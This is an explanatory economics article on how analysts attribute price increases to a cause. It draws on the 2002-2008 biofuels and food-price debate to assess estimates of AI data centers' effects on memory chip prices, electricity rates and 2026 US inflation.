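# Attributing price increases to AI demand: methods and lessons from the food versus fuel debate

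## Biofuels, data centers and the prices in dispute

Attributing a price change means estimating how much of it is due to a particular cause. In a well-known case, world food prices more than doubled between 2002 and 2008, while the United States and the European Union began turning far more maize and vegetable oil into motor fuel. Economists, and later governments, tried to work out how much of the price rise the fuel programs had caused, but their estimates differed widely.

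A similar argument is now under way about the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence. Data centers use large quantities of memory chips, electricity and land, and other people who need these things suspect that they are paying more as a result. Some of them probably are, but it is harder to determine how much more. Economists studying biofuels ran into many of the same difficulties almost twenty years ago.

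### Food prices from 2002 to 2008

*A Note on Rising Food Prices* (Mitchell, 2008), a World Bank working paper, tracked food prices with the International Monetary Fund's index of internationally traded food commodities. The index rose 130 percent from January 2002 to June 2008. Nearly two thirds of that increase came between January 2007 and June 2008, a period in which the index rose 56 percent. The index measures export prices in current dollars for goods like wheat and palm oil, not the prices shoppers pay.

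Grain prices were the first to rise, beginning a sustained climb in 2005 after a record harvest. The world grain crop of 2004/05 was 10.2 percent larger than the average of the previous three years. The 2005/06 crop was nearly as big, but consumption exceeded it and stocks fell. From January 2005 to June 2008, the price of maize almost tripled, wheat rose 127 percent and rice rose 170 percent. Fats and oils began rising in mid-2006, with palm oil ending up 200 percent above its January 2005 price and soybean oil 192 percent above. The rest of the index (sugar, citrus, bananas, shrimp and meat) rose 48 percent over the same three and a half years.

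The last stage looked partly like a panic. Wheat prices rose 88 percent during 2007. India banned rice exports on October 9 of that year, and Argentina, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine and Vietnam also restricted or banned grain exports. The price of rice then almost tripled between January and April 2008, although neither production nor stocks had changed much. Poor people in developing countries were spending about half of their household income on food, and several countries had food riots.

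Biofuels were one of many possible causes of the rise in food prices. Energy became more expensive, which raised the cost of fertilizer and transport. The dollar lost about 35 percent against the euro, which tends to raise any price quoted in dollars. Australia had droughts in both 2006 and 2007, Europe had poor crops in 2007, and China was importing more soybeans to feed its livestock. Investment funds were also putting more money into commodities. Anyone estimating how much biofuels raised prices has to decide how to treat each of these factors and the export bans, which raised prices but were themselves a response to earlier increases.

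### What the fuel laws required

The two main biofuels are ethanol and biodiesel. Ethanol, an alcohol blended into gasoline, comes from sugar crops such as cane and beets or starchy crops such as maize (corn). Biodiesel comes from vegetable oils or animal fats. The United States makes ethanol mostly from maize, Brazil makes it from sugar cane, and Europe makes biodiesel mainly from rapeseed oil. Ethanol plants use only the starch in the maize kernel, and about 30 percent of the kernel is left over as high-protein animal feed. A ton of maize used for ethanol therefore reduces the supply of livestock feed by less than a ton.

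Mitchell calculated that ethanol used 86 million tons of maize in 2007. This was about 11 percent of the world's production, but ethanol took up 70 percent of the growth in production between 2004 and 2007, mostly in the United States, the source of two thirds of the world's maize exports. Biodiesel used about 7 percent of the world's vegetable oil in 2007 and accounted for about a third of the growth in consumption since 2004.

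Governments had encouraged nearly all of this. The main American law is the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS), which requires set volumes of biofuel in motor fuel. Congress created it in 2005, with a target of 7.5 billion gallons by 2012, and enlarged it in 2007. *The Biofuels Blueprint* (Gerveni, Hubbs and colleagues, 2026) describes how the enlarged version works. The statute set a total of 9 billion gallons for 2008, rising to 36 billion by 2022. Within that total, it capped conventional biofuel, in practice corn ethanol, at 15 billion gallons a year from 2015. That was about 10 percent of the gasoline that forecasters at the time expected Americans to burn in 2015, and regulation limited the ethanol in ordinary gasoline to 10 percent. Each year the Environmental Protection Agency converts the volumes into percentages of the gasoline and diesel supply, and companies use tradeable credits to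 show that they have complied.

The statute assumed that most of the growth after 2015 would come from cellulosic fuels, made from the woody or fibrous parts of plants. Industry never produced these in quantity, and the agency required about 20 billion gallons in 2022 instead of 36 billion. The corn ethanol part of the requirement went ahead roughly as Congress had written it, so the shortfall matters less for food prices than it might seem.

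In addition to the mandate, the government supported biofuels with tax credits and a tariff. As of 2008, companies that blended ethanol into gasoline received a tax credit of 51 cents per gallon, and a tariff of 54 cents per gallon limited imports, including cheaper ethanol from Brazil. Biodiesel made from farm products had qualified for a tax credit of one dollar per gallon since January 2005.

A 2003 European Union directive told member states to take measures aimed at replacing 5.75 percent of the fossil fuel in transport with biofuels by 2010, but largely let them choose how. Several made blending compulsory, and many cut fuel taxes. Germany, for example, exempted biodiesel from about 47 euro cents of tax per liter before it changed its law in 2006. The EU also charged import duties on ethanol and biodiesel. Its biodiesel production grew from 0.28 billion gallons in 2001 to 1.78 billion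 in 2007.

### Memory, electricity and land in late 2026

DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, phones and servers. Large buyers pay contract prices, which they negotiate with chip makers every month or quarter. In October 2026 a common current-generation DDR5 chip sold for about $52, according to Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September, more than double the price at the end of 2025, and the tenth monthly record in a row, as AI demand kept even ordinary PC memory in short supply. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026), published on December 1, counted eight straight monthly increases for PC memory rather than ten, and found the rise slowing because PC demand was weak. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year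 earlier. Shipments grew only about 4 percent, so the average price must have been about 4.5 times what it was a year earlier. That average covers all kinds of DRAM, so it rises when the mix shifts toward expensive kinds, even if no single chip costs more. The research firm TrendForce forecast a price rise of 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter and smaller rises through 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

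Electricity prices have moved much less. The retail rate is the average price per kilowatt-hour on a customer's bill, and it covers power plants and wires as well as fuel. Observer Today's *State electric prices 56% higher than U.S. average* (2026) reported federal data that put the average U.S. household rate at about 18.2 cents in September 2026. That is 38.1 percent more than in September 2019 but only 0.7 percent more than a year earlier. Rates had risen faster the previous year. Utility Dive reported a 12-month rise of 5.5 percent for households in November 2025, and increases varied by state, with electricity rates up 20.3 percent in Pennsylvania and 18.6 percent in Ohio. In May 2026, the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecast that the household average would be 18.2 cents in 2026 and 18.7 cents in 2027, compared with 16.5 cents in 2024. Retail rates also depend on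 regulators, who decide how much of a utility's requested increase to grant. *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher* (Martucci, 2026) covered a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report which found that regulators granted 64 percent of the dollar value of such requests over five years.

Of the three, land has the current price that is hardest to estimate. DDR5 chips are roughly interchangeable, as are kilowatt-hours, but every parcel of land is different. Much of what a data center developer pays for is the grid connection and building permission that a site has or can get, and the field across the road may have neither. No federal agency publishes a monthly price for such sites. The evidence comes from individual sales, and those reported in the news tend to be expensive.

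### Price effect and share of the increase

In a simple market, the price settles where the amount sellers offer equals the amount buyers want. When a large new buyer enters, demand exceeds supply at the old price. The price rises until the extra production and the cutbacks by existing buyers together equal the amount the new buyer purchases.

How far a new buyer pushes up the price depends on how strongly sellers and existing buyers react. Economists measure this reaction as elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by one percent. Suppose that a 10 percent rise in the price of maize leads sellers to supply 2 percent more and existing buyers to use 3 percent less. The elasticity of supply is then 0.2 and the elasticity of demand is −0.3, and the price rise makes room for a new buyer who wants about 5 percent of the market. If both reactions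 were half as strong, the same buyer would push the price up by about 20 percent. A buyer with a small share of the market can therefore raise the price a lot when others react little. Where sellers can expand easily, even a very big buyer may hardly affect it.

To say what the new buyer did to the price, one has to compare the actual price with the price in some alternative course of events, which economists call the counterfactual. For biofuels this might be a world in which ethanol production stopped growing in 2004. Say that a price goes from 100 to 150, and that without the new buyer it would have reached 130. The buyer is then responsible for 20 of the 150, and there are two common ways to turn that into a percentage:

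- The **price effect** compares the 20 with the counterfactual price: 20/130, or about 15 percent. The price is 15 percent higher than it would have been.
- The **share of the increase** compares the 20 with the whole rise from 100 to 150: 20/50, or 40 percent. The buyer accounts for 40 percent of the rise.

Both figures are correct and describe the same event, so headlines with "15 percent" and "40 percent" can appear to conflict when they don't. The share also depends on the starting date. If the starting date is a little later, when the price was already 120, the total rise is only 30 and the same 20 makes up 67 percent of it, while the price effect is still 15 percent.

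Anyone can look up the 100 and the 150, but nearly all the work in attribution goes into estimating the 130, which nobody observes.

In 2008, economists' estimates of how much biofuels had contributed to rising food prices differed widely. Mitchell attributed 70 to 75 percent of the rise in food commodity prices to biofuels and the reactions they had set off. Edward Lazear, who chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, put ethanol's contribution at about 3 percent. John Lipsky of the International Monetary Fund looked at single crops and thought biofuels had caused 70 percent of the price rise for maize and 40 percent for soybeans. Keith Collins, a former chief economist at the Department of Agriculture, estimated about 60 percent for maize. All four published their estimates between May and July of that year, so differences in how recent their data were are unlikely to explain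 the range from 3 to 75 percent.

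## Which price is measured: the input, the product or the cost of living

Part of that range comes from measuring different prices. Lipsky and Collins gave figures for single crops, while the 3 percent is for a broad food index. Lazear (2008), in *Testimony of Edward P. Lazear*, also gave a figure for maize of about a third.

### One calculation with two answers

Lazear gave both figures to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on May 14, 2008. They cover the twelve months to March 2008, when the price of maize rose 37 percent. He estimated that growth in American ethanol production caused 7.5 percentage points of that rise, and growth in the rest of the world up to 5.5 more. Together they account for up to 13 of the 37 points, or about 35 percent. The International Monetary Fund's food index rose 43 percent over the same months. He attributed 1.2 points of that rise, or about 3 percent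 of it, to the same growth in ethanol production.

Maize made up only about 6 percent of the index. Even if ethanol had caused the entire rise in maize prices, it would have directly added only about 2 points to the index, or 5 percent of the index's rise. Ethanol's effect on food prices was therefore bound to be small unless expensive maize also made other foods expensive. It can do so because farmers who plant more maize plant less of other crops, and because livestock eat maize, so meat, milk and eggs cost more to produce.

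Critics charged that the White House had ignored these indirect effects. The National Chicken Council, the trade body for American chicken producers, released an analysis by one of them, the economist Thomas Elam. According to the council's *USDA Analysis Understates Impact of Ethanol Boom On Food Prices, Economist Says*, Elam objected that the 3 percent counted only the maize people eat directly, when most maize goes to animals. He put the true share at one third to two thirds, which he described as the view of most objective observers.

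The charge is wrong as it stands, because Lazear told the committee that the 1.2 points included crop substitution and spillovers into other foods. But Elam may have been right that the figure was too low. Maize made up 6 percent of the index, so 13 points on maize add about 0.8 points to the index. That leaves only about 0.4 points for the effect on soybeans, wheat, meat and everything else, and the testimony doesn't show how the White House arrived at it. In a similar calculation published through the Federal Reserve a year later, indirect effects made up more than half of what American biofuels had added to the same index.

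Elam also pointed out that much of the increase in farmers' costs had not yet reached shoppers. Livestock prices respond slowly to feed prices and can even fall at first, because farmers facing expensive feed slaughter more animals. Meat prices rise later, when herds are smaller, and a twelve-month window can miss much of that rise.

Mitchell's later World Bank paper restated the 3 percent as a rise of about 3 percent in retail food prices because of ethanol. In the testimony, the 3 percent was ethanol's share of the increase in the index. The testimony implies that the index stood at about 143, up from 100 a year before, and would have stood at 141.8 without the growth in ethanol, so the price effect was about 0.8 percent. This was also not an effect on retail food prices, which in the United States rose only 4.5 percent over the same twelve months.

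### Two estimates from 2009

The Federal Reserve calculation, published in March 2009, covered the two years to June 2008 and included all biofuels worldwide, among them biodiesel and Brazilian sugar ethanol. The economists first estimated how much the extra fuel use would raise each crop's price, given how strongly supply and demand usually respond. They then estimated the indirect effects from past correlations between crop prices. A 1 percent rise in maize, for example, had accompanied rises of about 0.55 percent in soybeans and 0.27 percent in wheat. They regarded these figures as an upper limit because bad weather can raise several crop prices at once. They then multiplied each crop's price effect by its weight in the IMF index. By this estimate, biofuels accounted for nearly 7 of the 55 points by which the index rose, or just over 12 percent of the rise.

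For Congress's budget office, Gecan, Johansson and FitzGerald (2009), in *The Impact of Ethanol Use on Food Prices and Greenhouse-Gas Emissions*, followed the price of maize all the way to American shops. They estimated that growth in US ethanol production had added 50 to 80 cents to a bushel of maize between April 2007 and April 2008, when the price rose from $3.39 to $5.14. They then counted three effects on the country's food bill of $1.1 trillion:

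- Food makers used about 1.4 billion bushels of maize directly. The extra cost was $0.7 to $1.1 billion, or about 0.1 percent of the bill.
- More expensive animal feed added 0.2 to 0.4 percent, on the assumption that farmers passed the whole cost on.
- Farmers needed about 6 million more acres for maize. If all of that land had come out of soybeans, the higher soybean price added 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

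The total was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points of a 5.1 percent rise in retail food prices. Energy had a larger effect, directly adding 1.1 to 1.8 points, depending on the energy price index.

| Estimate | Period | Growth counted | Share of the rise in maize | Share of the rise in food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazear | 12 months to March 2008 | Maize ethanol, worldwide | 35% (13 of 37 points) | 3% of the IMF index (1.2 of 43 points) |
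| Federal Reserve calculation | 24 months to June 2008 | All biofuels, worldwide | 17% (27 of 162 points) | 12% of the IMF index (7 of 55 points) |
| Gecan and colleagues | April 2007 to April 2008 | Ethanol, US only | 28–47% ($0.50–0.80 of $1.75) | 10–15% of US retail food (0.5–0.8 of 5.1 points) |

The shares are a poor guide to how much these economists disagreed. The Federal Reserve estimate of the effect on maize was twice the White House's in percentage points but half as large as a share of the price rise, because maize rose far more over the two years it covered. In the last column, the budget office's share is at least three times the White House's, although the price effects are almost the same. The White House estimated about 0.8 percent on internationally traded food, which rose 43 percent, and the budget office estimated 0.5 to 0.8 percent on American retail food, which rose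 only 5.1 percent.

### From a memory chip to the inflation rate

Estimates of AI's effect on prices also range from very large to very small, depending on which price one measures. Suppose that a laptop sells for $1,000 and contains $60 worth of memory, and that the price of memory then triples. The same laptop now needs $180 worth. If the maker adds exactly the extra cost to the price, the laptop costs $1,120, or 12 percent more. Suppose also that laptops make up 1 percent of household spending. The effect on the general price level is then

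200% × 6% × 1% = 0.12 percentage points,

where 6 percent is memory's part of the laptop's price. A tripling in the price of the input has become an increase of about a tenth of a percent in the cost of living.

The second step depends on pass-through, which is how much of a change in an input's price shows up in the final product's price. The example assumes that the maker passes on the added cost dollar for dollar. A company that keeps its percentage margin raises the price by more. If all the laptop's parts had cost $600 and now cost $720, such a company would raise the laptop's price by the same 20 percent, to $1,200. A company that still has cheap memory in stock, or fears losing customers, may raise the price by less for a time.

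Memory's share of a price increase also depends on which increase is the denominator. Suppose laptop prices rose 15 percent, with memory contributing 12 percentage points, and general inflation was 3 percent, with memory in laptops contributing 0.12 points. Memory is then responsible for 80 percent of the rise in laptop prices but only 4 percent of inflation. Its contribution is equivalent to 12 percent of the inflation above the central bank's 2 percent target. If AI caused only part of the rise in memory prices, AI's share is proportionally smaller in each case.

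Actual prices in 2026 also rose less for finished goods than for chips. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) reports that US producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose 26 percent in the year to April, the most since the series began in 1984. The record for computers and related equipment was a 7.8 percent rise in the year to February. Prices of some individual products rose more than that. *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Apple raised laptop and iPad prices by about 15 to 25 percent in June and blamed AI data centers' demand for memory and storage. One MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999.

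### AI's contribution to US inflation in 2026

Most economy-wide estimates use the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of consumer prices. The "core" version leaves out food and energy.

Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, made the simplest of these calculations for the Minneapolis Fed. Video and information processing equipment makes up 2.4 percent of the core index. Its price rose 12.2 percent in the year to July 2026, after falling 6.5 percent a year between 2015 and 2019. At that weight, the swing of 18.7 percentage points raises core inflation by a little over 0.4 points relative to the earlier trend. Core inflation was 3.3 percent at the time.

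About a third of the 0.4 points comes from the counterfactual assumption that prices would have kept falling at the old rate. This assumption is reasonable for electronics, which have been getting cheaper for decades, but the calculation also attributes the whole swing to AI. Tariffs on this equipment were low, which removes one rival explanation, though there may be others.

Banks mostly arrived at similar figures. Rugaber reported in July that many economists expected AI investment to add about half a point to core prices by the end of the year. According to 金融界's *AI投资热潮正给通胀加压* (2026), Goldman Sachs estimated in October that AI was adding 0.45 points to core inflation. The bank attributed about 0.20 of this to software and accessories, 0.15 to the parts in computers and other electronics (over the coming year), 0.05 to 0.10 to electricity and 0.05 to industrial metals. TD Economics estimated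 more, 0.7 to 0.8 points "so far this year". The period measured may explain some of the gap, since starting in January leaves out months of 2025 when some of these prices were still falling.

Goldman expected the contribution to drop to 0.1 points by the end of 2027, which could happen even if electronics stayed expensive. Inflation is the rate at which prices rise, so if memory prices jump and then stay high, their contribution to annual inflation falls to zero after a year.

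Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, estimated in November that AI caused about a quarter of above-target core inflation in the year to September, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Fed’s Bowman Says AI Now Drives About a Quarter of America’s Excess*. She attributed similar shares to tariffs and energy. This was her own estimate, and the Federal Reserve publishes no such statistic. Core inflation was a little over 3 percent, so a quarter of the excess over 2 percent is about 0.3 points, or roughly a tenth of all core inflation. Her estimate is therefore lower than Goldman's, although it sounds much bigger when expressed as a share of the excess.

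Comparisons between months also need care because the government planned to revise its method for the PCE index in September 2026. KPMG (2026) wrote that the revision could lower measured annual inflation by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, which is large relative to an AI effect of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

### The index for computer software and accessories

The largest item in Goldman's estimate, computer software and accessories, is also the least reliable, and Goldman attributed most of it to mismeasurement. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) examined the problem at the Federal Reserve Board in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*. The price index for this category had fallen by about 5 percent a year for 25 years. Between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose about 20 percent, an annual rate of 73 percent. This added 0.66 points to annualized core PCE inflation of 4.4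 percent. Over twelve months the contribution was only about 0.1 points, because prices were still falling in the earlier months. The contribution later grew. O'Trakoun found that in May the category was up 14.5 percent from a year earlier and added more than 0.15 points to overall PCE inflation.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices for software and accessories for its consumer price index (CPI), where the category has a weight of 0.035 percent of the core basket. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the same price series in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, where the category's weight is 1.2 percent, more than thirty times as much. The CPI weight is based on what households say they spend, while the PCE weight is based on what businesses say they sell to consumers, which may include software that people buy for work.

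The contents of the two categories don't match either. The CPI category includes flash drives and blank discs, while the PCE category includes no physical accessories. Flash drives contain memory chips, and Barbarino and colleagues found that the average price of the 20 best-selling drives online had risen about 70 percent since November. Households spend an average of $3.75 a year on portable memory, but the price of flash drives helps determine the recorded price of all consumer software in the PCE index. AI probably did make flash drives more expensive, but the index gives that increase too much weight. Removing the mismatch lowers the contribution to core inflation from 0.66 to 0.50 points.

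The other difficulty is accounting for changes in quality. The Bureau of Labor Statistics follows the price of the same item from month to month and makes no explicit adjustment for better software. If a company adds an AI assistant to a subscription and charges more, the index can record the whole increase as inflation, though customers are partly paying for something new. To gauge this effect, Barbarino and colleagues took the average improvement of leading AI models on benchmark tests over the period, 39 percent, and assumed that a quarter of it reached consumer software. The contribution then falls to 0.24 points. If half of the improvement reached consumer software, the contribution falls to 0.01 points.

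These assumptions are very rough. Better scores on mathematics and coding tests may do little for someone writing a letter, and a customer who never opens the assistant is just paying more. The economists concluded that measurement error might account for a quarter to well over half of the category's contribution. Taking out Goldman's entire 0.20 points for software would leave about 0.25 points for everything else.

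### Electricity in the inflation rate

The core index excludes household electricity bills, so core estimates include power only as far as businesses pass on their own electricity costs. *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, written for the Dallas Fed by Kay, Kilian and Taylor, estimates the effect on the full index. They modeled 22 regions of the US grid hour by hour from 2026 to 2030, including existing and planned power plants and data centers, and compared wholesale electricity prices with and without the data centers' demand.

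A rise in wholesale power prices has a much smaller effect on overall prices, because wholesale power accounts for about half of the retail price of electricity, and electricity for 1.27 percent of household spending. If wholesale prices rise 20 percent and utilities pass on the full cost, retail electricity prices rise 10 percent and the price index rises about 0.13 percent. Kay and colleagues estimated that data centers would add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation in 2030 under plausible assumptions. The effect could be up to 0.10 points larger if much less new solar and wind power is built than developers had proposed.

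They also ran an extreme case in which every proposed data center connects to the grid and runs at full power all the time. This adds 1.02 points in 2030, about eight times the top of the main range. They called this case highly implausible, since companies apply in several places for a data center they mean to build once. But they knew the maximum power use of only 62 percent of existing data centers and half of the planned ones, so the main range is uncertain too. The model also leaves out the cost of new power lines, which may also raise household bills.

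### Households that differ from the average

An inflation rate measures price changes for a household that spends its money in the average proportions. Lazear reported that the typical American spent just under 14 percent of their budget on food, compared with 43 percent in Africa and as much as 70 percent for people in sub-Saharan Africa living on less than a dollar a day. Poor people also buy food that is less processed. In the United States, according to Gecan and colleagues, farm commodities make up only about 19 percent of what consumers pay for food grown on American farms, and the rest covers costs such as labor, packaging and transport.

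These two differences multiply. If farm commodities become 10 percent more expensive, American food prices rise by about 2 percent, and the typical household needs roughly 0.3 percent more money to buy the same things. If a poorer family spends half its income on food, mainly grain that it cooks at home, and the raw commodity makes up 80 percent of what it pays, the same increase raises its food costs by 8 percent. It then needs 4 percent more money, about fifteen times the percentage for the typical American household. A family that grows more grain than it eats may gain instead, and local prices don't always follow world prices. But poor families in cities may have to cut back a lot even when the average consumer's cost of living rises only slightly.

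Buyers of the cheapest phones are in a similar position. Suppose a $120 phone contains $10 of memory, a $1,000 phone contains $20 of memory, and memory becomes four times as expensive. If the makers pass on the cost dollar for dollar, the cheap phone goes up by $30, or 25 percent, and the expensive one by $60, or 6 percent. A price index weights products by how much people spend on them, so if shops sell equal numbers of the two phones, the index rises by 8 percent. The maker of the cheap phone may also decide that nobody will pay $150 for it and stop selling it. The index then covers only the phones still on sale and leaves out the people who can no longer afford one.

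## Attribution by what other causes leave unexplained

After choosing which price to explain, an analyst still has to estimate what it would have been without the suspected cause. Mitchell calculated how much energy costs and the weak dollar had added to food prices, subtracted that from the total rise, and attributed most of the remainder to biofuels. This method, called residual attribution, assigns to one cause whatever the other measured causes leave unexplained. It requires no model of the biofuel market, and anyone can repeat it with a calculator.

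### How Mitchell reached 70 to 75 percent

Mitchell began with government surveys of what American farmers spend to grow maize, soybeans and wheat. Between 2002 and 2007, inputs that take a lot of energy to make or use (fertilizer, chemicals, fuel and electricity) added 11.5 percent on average to the cost of production. For transport, he compared crop prices inland with prices at Gulf ports. The gap had widened enough to add at most 10.2 percent to export prices. The two effects add up to 21.7 percent, but the price gap also includes charges such as insurance, which go up when crop prices rise. He therefore put the combined effect at 15 to 20 percent.

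Mitchell next accounted for the dollar, which had lost 26 percent against a basket of currencies weighted by trade in American bulk farm goods. Earlier research had found that when the dollar falls by 1 percent, commodity prices in dollars rise by 0.5 to 1 percent. Mitchell multiplied 26 by the midpoint, 0.75, and estimated that the dollar's fall had raised prices by about 20 percent.

Mitchell attributed 35 to 40 points of the 130-point rise in the food index to energy and the dollar, which he rounded to 25 to 30 percent of the rise. He wrote that "most of the remaining 70-75 percent" was due to biofuels "and the related consequences", by which he meant low grain stocks, shifts in land use, speculation and export bans. Because he wrote "most" and didn't say how much of the remainder had other causes, 70 to 75 percent is the upper limit of his estimate.

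Most people first heard of the calculation through a leak. According to Grist's *Biofuel bombshell*, the draft was dated April 8, 2008, and covered the period to February, when the index was up 140 percent. The Guardian reported on it in early July, days before a G8 summit. AFP's *Biofuels behind food price hikes* (2008) reported that biofuels had caused world food prices "to increase by 75 percent". In the draft, biofuels accounted for 75 percent of the increase, or about 105 of the 140 points. Khimm's *Have Biofuels Raised Food Prices By 75%?* quoted a Guardian passage that put this 75 percent beside 15 percent for energy and fertilizer, although the 15 was in index points. By coincidence, the draft also implied that biofuels had raised prices by close to 75 percent, since the index stood at 240 and would have stood at 135 without them, a difference of 78 percent.

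The Guardian's sources said the World Bank had held the paper back to avoid embarrassing President Bush. Mitchell said it was a working paper for internal discussion. Robert Zoellick, the Bank's president, called the estimate "probably at the far end" and mentioned others of 20 to 25 percent, according to Grist's *World Bank responds to Guardian biofuel report*. The Bank released a revised version later that month. Salmon, in *World Bank Biofuels Report Finally Released*, compared the two versions of the key passage and saw no evidence of censorship.

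### Causes that are missing or mismeasured

The subtraction gives the right answer only under four conditions:

- The list of other causes is complete.
- The estimate for each of them is correct.
- The contributions of different causes add up to the total.
- The events that Mitchell grouped with biofuels, such as export bans, really were consequences of biofuels.

John Urbanchuk attacked most of these within a week of the leak, in *Critique of World Bank Working Paper "A Note of Rising Food Prices"* (2008). He was a director at the consulting firm LECG, and the Renewable Fuels Association, the American ethanol industry's trade group, hosted his critique on its website. But he was right in his main complaint, that Mitchell had estimated the effects of oil and the dollar and attributed everything else to biofuels.

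Mitchell did not estimate how much the weather raised prices. He argued that Australia's droughts had reduced world grain exports by only about 4 percent, which other exporters could normally have made up. Headey and Fan, in *Reflections on the Global Food Crisis*, a 2010 study from the International Food Policy Research Institute, gave the weather a much larger role. They cited a rough estimate that droughts, poor harvests and export restrictions had raised wheat prices by about 44 percent, during a period when they rose 72 percent from trough to peak. The Australian drought accounted for about half of the 44 percent.

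Mitchell also did not subtract ordinary inflation. The index is in current dollars, but he subtracted only the energy-related part of farmers' costs. The cost of growing a bushel of soybeans rose 24.1 percent, and energy-intensive inputs accounted for 6.7 points of that. The other 17 points, for things like seed, machinery and land, stayed in the remainder. Some of that increase may belong there, because land rents rise when crops are expensive, but probably not all of it.

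The causes that Mitchell did measure are uncertain too. Headey and Fan thought his energy figure was "probably too low", since by their estimate oil-related costs on American farms had risen by almost 40 percent of revenues, but they couldn't say how much of this farmers had passed on. His cost data also end in 2007, and crude oil cost 94 percent more in July 2008 than a year earlier, according to Baffes and Haniotis (2010) in *Placing the 2006/08 Commodity Price Boom into Perspective*. The research Mitchell relied on for the dollar's effect allows anything from 13 to 26 points. Adding 15 to 20 points for energy brings the measured causes to between 28 and 46 points, which leaves 65 to 78 percent for biofuels. That range covers only the uncertainty Mitchell reported.

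Mitchell called his method "ad hoc" but defended it, arguing that formal models of the whole economy estimate long-run effects and miss short-run ones, which can be much larger. This is a good reason to look beyond such models, but attributing to biofuels the part of the price increase that other causes leave unexplained requires separate evidence.

Mitchell pointed to ethanol's large share of the growth in maize production and to changes in land use. Between 2001 and 2007, the eight largest wheat exporters expanded their rapeseed and sunflower fields by 8.4 million hectares, or 36 percent, while their wheat area shrank slightly. World wheat stocks fell by almost half over the same period. He calculated that stocks in 2007 would have been almost as large as in 2001 if farmers had planted the additional land with wheat and all the extra wheat had gone into storage.

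Urbanchuk answered that the world's wheat area had grown by 1.5 percent between 1999–2003 and 2004–2008, and that without the high prices that biofuels supported, farmers might have planted less of everything. The second point is a real problem for the simulation, which also assumes that nobody would have eaten any of the extra wheat. He was less convincing on maize, because even by his figures American ethanol alone took 58 percent of the growth in world production (42.6 million of 74 million tons), compared with Mitchell's 70 percent.

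Two years later Baffes and Haniotis, one of them at the World Bank, concluded that biofuels had affected food prices less than people first thought, and that investment funds might be partly responsible for the spike. They noted that biofuels took up only about 1.5 percent of the world's grain and oilseed land. Maize prices had also hardly moved when American ethanol production first expanded, then jumped as growth in ethanol use slowed.

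The Renewable Fuels Association, an ethanol lobby group, claimed in *World Bank Reverses Course on Blame for 2007/2008 Commodity and Food Price* (2010) that the paper showed the Bank had changed its mind, although both papers carry the Bank's notice that they express only their authors' views. The land figure proves little, because even a small new use can move prices a lot in a tight market, as Alexandratos (2008) noted of biofuels. The timing is harder to reconcile with Mitchell's account, unless stocks absorbed the new demand for a few years.

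### Why the shares depend on the order

Even with perfect measurements, the contributions may not sum to the total price increase, because the effects of some causes multiply. Mitchell added 15 to 20 points for energy to 20 points for the dollar, as if each had acted on 2002 prices. But a weaker dollar raises the dollar price of grain by a percentage, so it adds more to the price of a ton when other causes have already made grain more expensive.

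The following calculation uses Mitchell's inputs but is not his. If energy raised prices by 17.5 percent, the middle of his range, and the dollar raised them by 20 percent, the two together would have raised an index of 100 to 141 (1.175 × 1.20 = 1.41). The index actually reached 230, so the remainder, which Mitchell mostly assigned to biofuels, must have multiplied prices by 2.30 / 1.41 = 1.63.

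Biofuels account for 63 of the 130 points if they are counted first, raising the index from 100 to 163, and for 89 points if they are counted last, raising it from 141 to 230.

| Place of biofuels in the order | Index before biofuels | Points added by biofuels | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 63 | 49% |
| After energy, before the dollar | 117.5 | 74 | 57% |
| After the dollar, before energy | 120 | 76 | 58% |
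| Last | 141 | 89 | 68% |

The causes acted at the same time, so none of them naturally comes first. One solution is to average over all the possible orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. With three causes there are six orders, and biofuels' average share is 58 percent, or 59 percent if energy and the dollar count as a single cause. Logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, give almost the same answer, since log 1.63 is 59 percent of log 2.30.

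An average of this kind divides the whole rise among the causes and treats them all alike, but it doesn't describe any world that could have existed. The last row gives what food would have cost without the growth of biofuels, with oil and the dollar moving as they did. The index would have stood at 141, so biofuels account for 68 percent of the rise. Mitchell's subtraction gives 71 percent with the same inputs, so adding where he should have multiplied changed his answer to this question only slightly.

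Measuring every cause this way gives contributions that add up to more than the total increase. The index would have been 38 points lower without the weaker dollar and 34 points lower without the higher energy costs. Together with the 89 points for biofuels, that makes 161 points, although the index rose only 130. Each figure is correct by itself, but they overlap, so they can't be treated as separate shares of the increase. The price effect avoids this problem. In every row of the table, biofuels make food 63 percent more expensive than it would otherwise have been.

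Multiplying is harder to justify for energy than for the dollar, because a ton of fertilizer adds the same number of dollars to a farmer's costs whatever the price of grain. The true figures may therefore lie between the two methods' results.

### Rice and the export bans

Rice is a test case for counting follow-on events as effects of biofuels. Fuel producers didn't use rice, and Urbanchuk pointed out that it doesn't compete for land with maize, wheat or oilseeds. He thought it "a stretch" to blame biofuels for its price.

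Mitchell argued that biofuels had made wheat expensive, which worried governments about their grain supplies and led to the rice export bans and a rush of buying by importers. He had reasonable evidence for the later steps. Thai export prices climbed steadily in the weeks after India's ban, and neither the US Department of Agriculture nor the International Grains Council reported any other important event in the market. Still, he doubted the ban explained the whole increase.

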